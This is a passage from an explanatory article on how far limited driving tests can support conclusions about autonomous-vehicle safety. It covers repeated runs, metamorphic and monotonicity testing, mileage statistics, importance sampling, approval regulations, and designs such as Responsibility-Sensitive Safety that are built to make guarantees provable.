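because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After *n* passes without a failure, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below about 3/*n*. In other words, if it were any higher, so many passes would happen less than 5 per cent of the time.

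| Passes in a row | Upper limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten runs can miss an occasional failure. If Apollo has a one-in-five chance of hitting the waiting car on each run, it still has an 11 per cent chance of passing all ten.

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking a simulator with at least 30 scenarios, run ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run. The Carla scenarios in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) averaged about 13 minutes, which would lengthen the check to 65 hours. The check would detect a simulator as unreliable as Carla, but would usually miss a scenario that fails once in 50 runs.

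Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise an unreliable test from a single run, so that tests would not have to be repeated. The classifiers scored between 82 and 96 per cent on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Transfuser was left out because it was too demanding to run, so the approach is untested on the least repeatable kind of autopilot in their study.

Repeated runs also need to be independent. If an autopilot makes random choices and the tester fixes its random seed, it makes the same choices in every run, so three hundred passes give no more evidence about those choices than one. The tester has to vary the seed to find out how often the autopilot chooses badly, but keep it fixed to find out whether the simulator is repeatable.

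### Comparing runs without knowing the right answer

Once results are repeatable, the tester can compare different cases. Software testers call this metamorphic testing, and they use it when they don't know the correct output but do know how two outputs should be related. For example, a tester may not know the sine of 50 degrees but may know that it equals the sine of 130 degrees. A program that gives two different values is wrong about at least one of them.

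Similarly, a tester may not know whether an autopilot should go first when the arriving vehicle is 42 m away. But if it does so successfully, it should also go first at 55 m if it is rational. Testers can also compare behaviour before and after restarting a drive partway, rotating the map, or adding a vehicle that should not matter. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, rotating the map and adding such a vehicle each changed the behaviour of some autopilots.

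To check rationality, the tester can find a case in which the autopilot successfully goes first, and repeat it to make sure the success was not luck. The tester then keeps the ego vehicle's start the same, moves one or both of the other vehicles further away, and runs this easier case. If the autopilot crashes or waits in the easier case, it violates rationality. The comparison is useless if the autopilot waits or crashes in the first, harder case, so the best starting points lie just beyond the distance at which the autopilot switches from waiting to going first.

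The lane-change results that Li and colleagues published for Carla's autopilot in 2024 show why the choice of cases to compare matters. In one series of tests, with one of the two distances fixed at 19.4 m, the autopilot changed lanes safely when the other distance was 35, 40 or 45 m but had an accident at all nine larger distances, from 50 to 320 m. The same happened when the fixed distance was 20.0 m. A tester who compared only neighbouring distances would see the change from safe lane changes to accidents only between 45 and 50 m. A tester who started from the success at 35 m and picked a larger distance at random would have a 9 in 11 chance of finding an accident.

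Some of these accidents may not be irrational, because the other cars in the 2024 tests drove themselves. The tester should disregard any pass in which the ego vehicle crossed behind the arriving vehicle. Metamorphic tests can't replace the oracle, because an autopilot that always crashed would pass them all.

To check determinacy, the tester compares two drives instead of two verdicts, and has to decide how large a difference counts. One way to decide is to run the complete drive ten times first and note how much the car's position and speed vary at each point. A restarted drive that stays within this range is no evidence against determinacy. The tester should also record whether the restart changed the verdict, since some differences are harmless.

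### How many easier cases should a tester try?

The formula for repeated runs also applies to randomly chosen cases. If a share *p* of the easier cases fail, the tester has a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure after about 3/*p* random tests. Li and colleagues found irrational safety failure rates between 1.7 and 7.3 per cent among the end-to-end autopilots. The tester needs about 40 tests at the highest rate and about 175 at the lowest. At 20 seconds each, 175 tests take just under an hour.

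This works if failures are spread evenly, but they may be concentrated. In the grid used earlier, a pass in one boundary test covered 527 easier cases. If nine of those failed, the failure rate for that start would be 1.7 per cent. But if the grid's other 199 starts had no failures and about as many easier cases each, only about one case in 12,000 would fail in the whole grid, and the tester would need about 35,000 random tests to have the same chance of finding a failure.

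### Testing whether a whole grid is consistent

Computer scientists have studied a general version of this problem. Suppose the ego vehicle's start and the front vehicle are fixed, and the arriving vehicle can start at any of *N* distances. The tester writes a row of entries in order of increasing distance, with 1 for each distance at which the autopilot successfully goes first and 0 for every other distance. If the autopilot is rational, the row is monotone, meaning it consists of zeros followed by ones. A row is ε-far from monotone if the tester would have to change at least a fraction ε of its entries to make it monotone.

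A short argument shows how many random tests will expose a row that is 10 per cent far from monotone.

1. Divide the row at any point. Changing the ones on the near side and the zeros on the far side would make the row monotone, so together they number at least 0.1*N*.
2. Move the dividing point outwards one place at a time. Each step either adds a one to the near side or removes a zero from the far side, so at some point the two numbers are equal. Each is then at least 0.05*N*.
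3. A random test therefore has at least a 5 per cent chance of hitting one of those ones, and at least a 5 per cent chance of hitting one of those zeros.
4. After 72 random tests, the chance of having missed either group is at most 2 × 0.95⁷², which is just under 5 per cent. Otherwise, the tester has found a success and, at a greater distance, a case without one.

The number of tests required does not depend on the number of possible distances, so 72 tests are enough for a hundred distances or a million. By the same argument, 736 tests are enough for a row that is only 1 per cent far from monotone.

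For rationality, the tester has to vary the front vehicle's distance too, which turns the row into a grid. Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues (1999), in *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity*, gave tests for grids with any number of dimensions. More recently, Black, Chakrabarty and Seshadhri (2023), in *A $d^{1/2+o(1)}$ Monotonicity Tester for Boolean Functions on $d$-Dimensional Hypergrids*, proved that for a pass/fail function on a grid with *d* dimensions, a tester exists that needs

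ε⁻² · *d*^(1/2 + O(1/log log *d*))

tests. It never rejects a monotone function, it rejects one that is ε-far from monotone with a probability of at least 2/3, and it chooses all its tests in advance. The O(…) stands for a term that shrinks towards zero as *d* grows. The number of points along each side of the grid again does not appear, and the result also holds for continuous quantities such as real distances.

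The basic step is the comparison described above, which picks a random case, moves to a random easier one, and rejects if the vehicle passes the first but fails the second. Black and colleagues add comparisons that shift both cases together.

Their formula describes how the number of tests grows when *d* is large. Testing rationality involves only two dimensions for each start of the ego vehicle, because the criticality order does not rank different starts. For a fixed number of dimensions, an earlier method that chooses each test based on previous results needs a number of tests proportional to 1/ε, so halving the share of violations to be detected doubles that number. The constant of proportionality matters when every test is a simulation, but the theory does not specify it.

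A grid that passes this kind of test is probably close to monotone. A small pocket of failures barely changes the grid's distance from monotone, so the test is likely to miss it. If rationality fails in 30 cases out of 300,000, changing at most 0.01 per cent of the grid's entries would make it monotone. Those 30 cases could still represent a situation that is common on real roads, such as a particular gap at a particular speed.

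### When the grid keeps changing

All these results assume that each case has one fixed verdict. The autopilot in the earlier example fails 5 per cent of its runs whatever the distances. In a single comparison, it has a 4.75 per cent chance (0.95 × 0.05) of passing the harder case and failing the easier one. In 100 comparisons, the chance of at least one such apparent violation is over 99 per cent. So a method that can't wrongly reject a consistent autopilot when verdicts are fixed will almost always wrongly reject this one.

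The tester can instead define rationality in terms of probabilities, so that an easier case must not have a higher failure probability than a harder one. Checking this requires running each case repeatedly. Suppose the harder case passes ten runs out of ten and the easier case fails four out of ten. If both had the same failure probability, all four failures would fall in the easier case only 4.3 per cent of the time, so this is fair evidence of irrationality. With three failures, the probability rises to 10.5 per cent. Checking a single suspicious pair this way takes 20 runs, and a tester who examines 100 pairs will see a few results this striking by chance.

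Canonne, Grigorescu and colleagues (2019) developed a tolerant test, which also accepts functions that are only nearly monotone, and extended it to functions with values anywhere between 0 and 1, such as failure probabilities. Here too, the number of values the tester must look up does not depend on the size of the grid. But the method assumes that the tester can look up each value directly. A driving test gives only a pass or a fail, so the tester would first have to estimate each probability from repeated runs.

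### Does the check use up the saving?

The rationality assumption lets a tester skip most of the tests, but checking it requires running some of them. In the earlier example, 261 boundary tests stood for much of a grid of 300,000 cases. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the easier cases fails, the tester needs about 3,000 random tests, more than ten times the number of boundary tests. Showing that fewer than one in 100,000 fails takes about 300,000 tests, as many as there are cases in the grid.

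A further objection is that the check either leaves the rationality assumption unproved or makes it unnecessary. If 3,000 random easier cases all pass, the tester already knows, without assuming rationality, that fewer than about one in 1,000 fails. Rationality would add the claim that none fails, but the sample doesn't support that claim.

The objection is much weaker when the assumption is badly wrong, because a single repeatable violation refutes it. A few dozen tests are often enough to show that an autopilot is not rational, and the tester then knows not to rely on a small test set. It is harder to justify accepting an autopilot as rational.

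A tester may be able to check rationality at one junction and use the result at others, because rationality concerns how an autopilot makes decisions. Suppose a tester must cover 100 junction layouts, each with its own grid of 300,000 cases. Running 3,000 random tests for every layout would take 300,000 tests. Checking rationality once with 3,000 tests and then running 261 boundary tests per layout would take 29,100, about a tenth as many.

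This works only under a strong uniformity hypothesis, that nothing affecting the autopilot's decisions has changed between the check and its later use. The autopilots that behaved differently when Li and colleagues rotated the scene would violate this hypothesis even for two copies of the same junction facing different directions. Changing the simulator can also invalidate the check. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that multiple studies have found that the same test can give different results in different simulators.

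Huai and colleagues state that their replayed tests give the same outputs on a new software version as long as the planning module is unchanged. If a developer updates only the camera software of a modular autopilot, an earlier check of the planner still holds for the inputs it covered, but the new camera software may send the planner different inputs. Retraining an end-to-end autopilot can change any of its decisions, so the tester has to repeat all the checks.

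A tester could spot-check each new version on 40 random easier cases instead of repeating the whole check. This would probably expose a version that fails 7.3 per cent of easier cases, but a version that fails one in 1,000 would pass all 40 about 96 per cent of the time.

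## What other grounds are there for generalising from a limited number of driving tests?

Testers can refute the rationality assumption with a few dozen runs, but they can hardly prove it. They may therefore prefer to generalise on other grounds, each with its own assumption.

| Method | What the tester assumes | What a good result shows | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | The tests represent real traffic. | The average failure rate is probably below a limit. | Millions to billions of miles |
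| Importance sampling | The tester knows how common each kind of situation is. | The same, from fewer tests | Traffic data, and a good guess at where failures occur |
| Bounded sensitivity | A small change in the start has a limited effect. | All starts near a tested one also pass. | Finding the limit, and many runs near the edge of safety |
| Quantitative verification | A simplified model matches the autopilot closely enough. | Most of a range of situations is probably safe. | A separate model for each traffic scenario |
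| Combinatorial coverage | Each failure depends on only a few factors. | No combination of that many factors causes a failure. | Test numbers that grow steeply with the number of factors combined |
| Approval tests | The car behaves consistently between the tested points. | The car meets the requirement at those points. | A few runs on a track |

### Counting miles

If the tester samples real traffic at random, the failure rate in the sample is an estimate of the failure rate in all such traffic, even if the autopilot makes its decisions by rolling dice.

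In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how many test miles are needed, which depends on what the miles are meant to show. Their benchmarks were American drivers' 2013 rates of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the miles would show, with 95 per cent confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
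| The rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20 per cent lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

The first row applies the 3/*n* rule for repeated runs to miles. The second follows from how many failures the tester must observe. A count of *x* random events typically varies by about √*x*, so an estimate to within 20 per cent requires (1.96/0.2)², or about 96, deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, observing that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles.

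The 11 billion miles in the third row give an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating the improvement. With 5 billion miles the chance is only 50 per cent, so the tester would fail to demonstrate a real 20 per cent improvement half the time. If the car were only 5 per cent safer, the tester would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human rate as exactly known, although it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

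They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, which would need 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles and about 500 years to drive the 11 billion. Fleets have since grown. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Its cars drove about 50 million of those in the last three months of that period, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At that pace, 11 billion miles would still take about 55 years.

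Waymo has already driven enough miles to support a conclusion about injuries. Its published rates imply about 180 crashes with injuries, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers over the same distance. Chance alone can't explain a difference that large, though the human figure includes an estimate for crashes unreported to the police. But Clubic notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately. Even if none had occurred in 271.3 million miles, the tester could conclude only that the rate was probably below 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is about the human average.

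In their 2025 paper, Li and colleagues name a much stricter target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. Demonstrating this would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 7.5 billion miles at 25 miles per hour. At that speed, Waymo's total mileage comes to about 11 million hours, less than 4 per cent of what is needed. If "failure" means a fatal crash, the human rate is about 27 times the target. If it means any crash with an injury, whoever is at fault, the rate for Waymo's cars is more than 1,600 times the target.

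### Which miles count

A mileage figure is an average over the roads and software versions it covers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports that the rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, and 4 per cent higher in Austin, although the Austin sample was small. The average for four cities would have been a poor prediction for some of them, and is an even weaker basis for predicting the rate in a fifth.

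Waymo's safe miles on city streets were not evidence of how its cars would handle roadworks on motorways, and the human crash rates in its comparison exclude motorways. The Bulgarian newspaper СЕГА reported in *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its motorways in November 2026, after three of them drove into a construction zone and another tried to get around police vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles over eleven incidents in closed lanes, none of which caused a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). Boundary tests would not have covered these cases either, because roadworks fall outside nominal conditions. A random sample of motorway driving would include them as often as they occur.

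Kalra and Paddock's calculation also leaves out everything a tester knew before testing. A contributor to a system safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) that nobody would develop a vehicle without good reasons to expect it to be safe, so the useful question is how much the test miles add to those reasons.

Suppose a car fails either once in a billion miles or once in 10 million, and the tester gives the worse rate a 10 per cent probability before testing. The car has a 5 per cent chance of driving 30 million miles without a failure at the worse rate, and a 97 per cent chance at the better rate. If it does so, the probability of the worse rate falls to about 0.6 per cent. If the tester had started at 50 per cent, the probability would fall to about 5 per cent. The contributor concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving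 depends heavily on confidence before it.

### Importance sampling

Most miles are uneventful, so a tester may want to run dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each failure a weight. If a situation *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in traffic and *q*(*x*) in the tests, the estimated failure rate from *n* tests is

(1/*n*) · Σ *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*),

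where the sum runs over the tests that failed.

Suppose one merge in a thousand is tight, and the autopilot fails 2 per cent of tight merges and no others. Its failure rate is then 2 in 100,000, so a tester sampling ordinary traffic would need 5 million merges to see 100 failures. If half the tests are tight merges, 10,000 tests are enough. Each failure then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002/10,000, which is again 2 in 100,000.

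The tester has to know how common tight merges are. If the tester assumes one in a thousand and the true share is three in a thousand, the estimate is three times too low. The tester also has to guess correctly where the failures are. A single failure in an ordinary merge would have a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and would make the estimate eleven times higher. With few tests of ordinary merges, whether that failure turns up is a matter of luck.

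Li and colleagues found failure rates near the switch from waiting to going first. The same weighting could in principle turn these into rates for ordinary traffic, if a tester knew how often traffic produces each combination of distances and speeds.

### Letting a run cover its neighbourhood

Another approach builds on robustness tests, which Li and colleagues describe as making small changes to check that the effects are also small. If a tester knows how small the effects are, one run can cover all nearby starting conditions.

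Let *m*(*x*) be the safety margin in a run that starts from *x*, such as the distance left between the car and an obstacle. The assumption is that, for some number *L*,

|*m*(*x*) − *m*(*x*′)| ≤ *L* · |*x* − *x*′|.

If the run from *x* ends with a positive margin, every start closer to *x* than *m*(*x*)/*L* is also safe, because the margin can't shrink to zero over so short a distance.

Suppose a car brakes at 4 m/s² for a wall 30 m away, and the tester varies its starting speed *v*. The car stops with 30 − *v*²/8 metres to spare. At speeds up to 15 m/s, each extra metre per second reduces this margin by at most 3.75 m, so *L* is 3.75. A run at 5 m/s ends with 26.9 m to spare and covers speeds within 7.1 m/s of that, from 0 to 12.1 m/s. A run at 13.5 m/s ends with 7.2 m to spare and covers 11.6 to 15 m/s. Together, the two runs cover every speed from 0 to 15 m/s.

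A tester who assumed that a pass at one speed counts for all lower speeds would need only one run, at 15 m/s. Using the sensitivity bound requires more runs, but the tester doesn't have to know which speeds are harder. The number of runs needed rises steeply near the highest speed from which the car can stop. That speed is 15.49 m/s, so a run at 15.4 m/s would cover only about 0.09 m/s on either side.

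The number of runs needed also rises with the number of quantities that vary. The worst cases for a merge had 20 million starting positions on the earlier grid of four numbers. If each run covered two grid steps in both directions for all four numbers, it would cover 5⁴ = 625 positions, and the tester would still need at least 32,000 runs.

For the braking car, *L* follows from a formula, but deriving it for a neural network requires analysing the network and the physics together. Two runs whose outcomes differ by more than *L* allows can refute a proposed value of *L*, but no number of runs can confirm it.

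### Why a go-or-wait decision breaks the bound

Suppose the ego vehicle from the earlier example, 20 m from the conflict point at 5 m/s, goes first whenever the arriving vehicle is at least 38 m away. When the arriving vehicle is 37.9 m away, the ego vehicle brakes and stops 16.9 m before the conflict point. A tester who believed that *L* was 1 would then count every distance within 16.9 m of the tested one, from 21 m to 54.8 m, as safe. But at 38.1 m the ego vehicle accelerates and the two collide, because it takes 2.62 seconds to reach the conflict point and the arriving vehicle takes 2.54.

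A larger value of *L* would not help, because two distances on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together and still lead to a stop in one case and a crash in the other. If the car decided correctly, it would not crash, but the outcome would still jump at the switch, since the car would either stop short of the conflict point or drive past it.

A smoother autopilot would not solve the problem. If the ego vehicle's position at the end of the test changed gradually with the arriving vehicle's distance, then at some distance between those where it waits and those where it goes, it would end the test on the conflict point.

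The tester can instead apply the bound separately to runs where the car waited and runs where it went first. This works only if the car makes the same decision throughout each neighbourhood. In some of Apollo's merges, the outcome switched twice as the arriving vehicle's starting distance increased. To rule out a double switch between two tested distances, the tester has to assume that the outcome switches only once, which is close to assuming rationality.

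### Verifying a simplified model

Engineers may be able to prove something about a simpler model of an autopilot, even though they can't prove much about the whole system. Li, Qin and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that tested the eight autopilots, take this approach in *QuantiVA*. They build a surrogate model of how the autopilot behaves in one traffic scenario and prove safety properties of the surrogate. These properties then apply to the autopilot with a probabilistic guarantee.

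As a simple example of such a guarantee, suppose a surrogate predicts how close two cars come to each other, and the tester can prove from its formulas that the predicted gap is at least 2 m for every start in some region. The tester then compares the surrogate with the real autopilot in 3,000 new simulations from random starts in that region. If no prediction is wrong by more than 1 m, the tester can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error exceeds 1 m in less than 0.1 per cent of the region. With the same confidence, the real gap is at least 1 m in at least 99.9 per cent of the region.

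One surrogate may not fit a whole scenario, so QuantiVA divides the range of starting conditions into parts. It finds some parts safe, with varying levels of guarantee, and others unsafe, each with a confirmed example of a failure. This division might also separate starting conditions in which a car waits from those in which it goes first. The researchers applied the method to InterFuser, certified five scenarios as safe and found three discrepancies in its behaviour that they say ordinary testing could hardly detect.

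The method does not assume rationality or determinacy, but its conclusion is weaker than those assumptions would support. If a tester draws starting conditions evenly from a region, the remaining 0.1 per cent is a share of that region, not of real traffic. The certificate also covers only the scenario for which the surrogate was built, so a different junction requires new work.

### Covering combinations

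Weather, lighting and vehicle type don't lie on a scale as distance does, so a sensitivity bound is of little use for them. Combinatorial testing handles such factors by assuming that each failure depends on only a few of them. The tester then covers every combination of values within each small group of factors, rather than every combination across all of them.

With three factors that can each be present or absent, there are eight possible tests. Four of these tests are enough to include every combination of any two factors.

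| Test | Rain | Darkness | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

If the car fails to see pedestrians in the dark, test 2 exposes the fault. If it fails to see them only when it is both dark and raining, it passes all four tests. The number of tests avoided grows quickly with the number of factors. Ten such factors give 1,024 possible tests, but six are enough to cover all pairs.

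NIST's *Autonomous Systems*, a page by the American national metrology institute, states that all or nearly all failures involve no more than six factors, so covering combinations of five to seven factors can provide high assurance. Its example is a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. Testing all pairs of factors could easily have missed that combination.

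NIST also cites a 2023 comparison by Klück and colleagues in which tests covering all combinations of three factors found every type of fault, while random and search-based tests did not in every experiment. This is encouraging, but the result covers only the faults in that study. A neural network's response to an image can depend on thousands of pixels at once, so it is unclear what a limit of six factors would mean for such a network. NIST calls testing autonomous systems with neural networks an unsolved problem.

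Covering six factors at a time also takes many tests, at least 2⁶ = 64 if each factor has two values and at least a million if each has ten. It saves no tests for the merge, which has only four numbers, because covering all combinations of four means testing everything. The tester would also have to divide the distances into classes and assume that one distance represents its whole class. In one series of lane changes, Carla's autopilot succeeded at 45 m and had an accident at 50 m, so a tester who put 40 to 50 m in one class would have missed the change.

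Combinatorial coverage is therefore more useful for choosing the weather, light and road layouts in which to run boundary tests than for replacing those tests. It can also measure how much existing tests cover. The first three tests in the table, for example, cover nine of the twelve possible pairs, and a tester who had run only those could test the missing three next. NIST recommends measuring coverage this way for systems in which code-based measures don't apply.

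### What approval rules infer

Regulators also generalise from a few tests. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which first took effect on 22 January 2020, covers automatic emergency braking in passenger cars and light vans. India based a national standard, ARAI's *AIS 185* (2026), on it. The Australian Government (2021) accepts the regulation's technical requirements for avoiding other cars as equivalent to Australia's own.

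The regulation sets its performance requirement for a range of speeds, but a laboratory can test only some of them. Suppose a requirement applies from 10 to 60 km/h and the laboratory tests at 20, 40 and 60 km/h. A system that failed to brake between 47 and 50 km/h would pass. To approve a system for the whole range, the regulator has to assume that it behaves consistently between the tested speeds. Li and colleagues need the same uniformity hypothesis between starting speeds.

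A European Commission proposal, since superseded by a later text, addressed this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, it would have clarified that laboratories may test at any other speed within the range. It would also have let them check that the braking system did not switch off or unreasonably change its control strategy in conditions outside the performance requirement. Testing at an unannounced speed makes it risky for a manufacturer to tune a system to the published speeds, but it is a weak way to find faults. In the example, one extra speed chosen at random would have a 6 per cent chance of falling between 47 and 50 km/h.

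According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152*, amendments to the regulation that took effect in January 2021 dealt with the number of test runs and the analysis of failures. If a rule required two passes and allowed one repeat after a failure, a system that failed 10 per cent of its runs would still meet it 97 per cent of the time. The probability of passing the first two runs would be 0.81, and the probability of passing two out of three after one failure would be 0.162. Finding out why a run failed can be more informative than repeating it, because a badly placed target has very different implications from a fault in the system.

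Simulation would make it practical to run more tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2023) includes a French proposal to allow computer simulation of the track tests and the Japanese expert's reply that real driving conditions had to be considered.

The regulation on automated driving systems that the UN forum adopted in June 2026 has a much wider scope. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), it is numbered 185 and covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some small four-wheeled vehicles. In University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the vehicle safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes it as neutral about technology and how the vehicle is used, with uniform performance requirements and testing. Connected Automated Driving explains that the regulation is built around a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, in which the manufacturer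 must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk.

For emergency braking, a regulator can specify a target and a few speeds, because every car has the same task. It would be much harder to write one such list for both a city bus and a motorway lorry. With a safety case, the manufacturer is largely responsible for explaining why the situations it tested can stand for those it didn't. If it relies on mileage, it needs evidence that the miles represent the roads where the vehicle will drive. If it relies on a few boundary tests, rationality and determinacy become premises of the safety case, and an assessor can ask for evidence for them.

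## Can an autopilot be built so that the assumptions hold?

A manufacturer could more easily convince an assessor that its autopilot is rational and determinate if engineers designed it that way from the start. Li and colleagues recommend this approach and argue that it is the only realistic way to get reliability guarantees. They think rationality is at least theoretically possible in traditional design, where engineers write the decision rules, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it in an end-to-end system. They also describe a way to build in determinacy.

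### One function for the whole manoeuvre

Li and colleagues propose that the autopilot compute each manoeuvre with a fixed transition function, which gives the car's next state from its current state and surroundings. The engineer can derive the function from formulas or measure it.

For example, a braking car could recalculate the constant deceleration that would stop it exactly at a wall in every cycle. From speed *v* at distance *x*, that deceleration is *v*²/(2*x*). At 20 m/s and 50 m from the wall, it is 4 m/s². When the car has slowed to 15 m/s, it has 28.1 m left, and the formula again gives 4 m/s². A car that starts at that speed and distance therefore brakes just as the first one did from that point.

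This rule applies the full 4 m/s² at once, which is uncomfortable. A timer could increase the braking gradually, but it would reset at every restart. The designer could instead make the next braking rate depend on the car's current deceleration, which its sensors can measure. The tester needs to include deceleration in the state anyway if the brakes take time to respond.

A transition function doesn't make an autopilot rational. The comfortable autopilot described earlier, which accelerated too gently when the arriving vehicle was further away, could calculate its acceleration from the current state alone. Determinacy doesn't imply good driving either. LGSVL's autopilot was the only one of the eight with determinate braking, but it had the highest rate of transition failures in merges.

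### A speed rule that always leaves room to stop

Bozga and Sifakis design for safety directly. In their 2022 system, a central program gives each car a free space of length *f* on the road ahead. In each cycle, the car may choose a speed only if

*δ* + *B*(*v*′) ≤ *f*,

where *δ* is the distance it covers during the cycle and *v*′ is its speed at the end. In their simplest version, the car can accelerate, hold its speed or brake, and it chooses the fastest option that satisfies the rule.

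The table applies this to a car at 10 m/s, using their example values of a one-second cycle, acceleration of 2.5 m/s² and braking of 3.4 m/s².

| Option | Distance covered | New speed | Distance then needed to stop | Free space required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 8.3 m | 6.6 m/s | 6.4 m | 14.7 m |
| Hold | 10.0 m | 10.0 m/s | 14.7 m | 24.7 m |
| Accelerate | 11.3 m | 12.5 m/s | 23.0 m | 34.2 m |

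With 30 m of free space, the car holds its speed. It then has 20 m left and needs 14.7 m to stop, so it can still brake safely in the next cycle. Once the car begins braking, it never needs more space than its stopping distance at that moment, so a car that starts with enough room always has a safe option.

The car also needs a guarantee that it will keep the road it is relying on, so the central program's contract requires each new free space to include at least the unused part of the old one. This is an assume-guarantee argument, in which each part is guaranteed to behave safely as long as the others meet their own guarantees. The cycle-by-cycle proof described earlier is sound even though the cars and the program depend on each other, because the program relies only on what the cars have just done, and the cars rely only on the space they have just received.

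The proof covers every combination of speeds and distances, so a tester doesn't have to infer safety in easy cases from success in hard ones. The car's behaviour doesn't have to change smoothly with the available room for the car to be safe. Starting at 5 m/s, it drives safely with either 14.5 m or 14.6 m of free space. With 14.5 m, it holds its speed for two seconds. With 14.6 m, it accelerates for a second, then has to brake, and is doing only 4.1 m/s after two seconds.

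Testers still have to check that the real car meets its contract. If the car could brake at only 2 m/s² on a wet road, it would need 25 m to stop from 10 m/s instead of 14.7 m, and the proof would not apply. Bozga and Sifakis's 2024 paper, which removes the central program, is also theoretical. They list implementation and validation in simulation as further work.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

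Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed another set of rules in 2017, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Its best-known rule tells a car how much distance to keep from the car in front:

*d* = max(0, *v*ᵣ*ρ* + *aρ*²/2 + (*v*ᵣ + *aρ*)²/(2*b*ᵣ) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f)).

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The rear car may accelerate at up to *a* during its reaction time *ρ*, then brakes at no less than *b*ᵣ. The front car brakes at no more than *b*_f. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it reacts, the third is its stopping distance after that, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

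If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a* = 2 m/s², *b*ᵣ = 4 m/s² and *b*_f = 8 m/s², the rear car must stay at least 40.4 m behind the front car.

| Change | Required distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car drives at 25 m/s | 72.3 m |
| Reaction time is 1 s | 56.5 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car drives at 25 m/s | 26.3 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |

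The formula is monotone in every variable. The distance never falls when *v*ᵣ, *ρ*, *a* or *b*_f increases, and never rises when *v*_f or *b*ᵣ increases. An engineer who knows only a range for each quantity can therefore use the worst end of each range. For example, if the front car's speed is between 18 and 22 m/s, the 45.1 m calculated for 18 m/s is enough for the whole range.

In *Modeling and Analysing Cyber-Physical Systems in HOL-CSP*, Crisafulli, Taha and Wolff checked the safety argument with Isabelle, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. They found mistakes in the original pencil-and-paper proof, although its conclusion was right. One step assumed that two braking cars can't collide during an interval if the front car is ahead at the start and the end.

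A small example shows the error in that step. A rear car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 10 m/s², while a front car 1.8 m ahead, travelling at 4 m/s, brakes at 1 m/s². The calculated positions put the front car ahead after one second, but they cross before then, so the cars would have collided. RSS would never have allowed such a small gap, so the fault is in the proof, not the rule.

The corrected proof, which is about 700 lines long, shows that the gap always stays larger than the difference between the two cars' stopping distances. Crisafulli and colleagues extended it to any number of cars in a lane, and to the sideways distance between cars, which required 64 cases. They also proved that the rear car can safely calculate the gap it needs from the acceleration it chooses instead of the maximum. In the example, 35 m is enough if the rear car holds its speed, so it doesn't have to brake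 when the gap is between 35 and 40.4 m.

When the gap is large enough, the basic rule allows any acceleration up to the maximum, and the proof covers all of them. A car could choose its acceleration at random within these limits and still be safe. It could also behave differently after a restart without losing the guarantee, because every state on a safe drive satisfies the condition the proof needs. A car that obeys RSS therefore needs neither rationality nor determinacy to follow another car safely.

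The proof also suggests which tests to run. It treats different situations separately, and Crisafulli and colleagues propose testing each one, especially near the points where the argument changes. For instance, the tester checks that the car brakes at *b*ᵣ or more whenever the gap is too small. Using a single test for each situation still requires a uniformity hypothesis, but the proof gives a reason for where the boundaries between situations are drawn.

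### Building consistency into a neural network

Engineers can make a neural network monotone in chosen inputs, meaning that raising any of those inputs never lowers the output. A network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, passes the sums through simple functions, and repeats these steps on the results. The network is monotone in an input if none of the weights between that input and the output is negative and none of the functions ever decreases. Some monotone networks divide the sums into groups, take the largest in each group, and then take the smallest of those.

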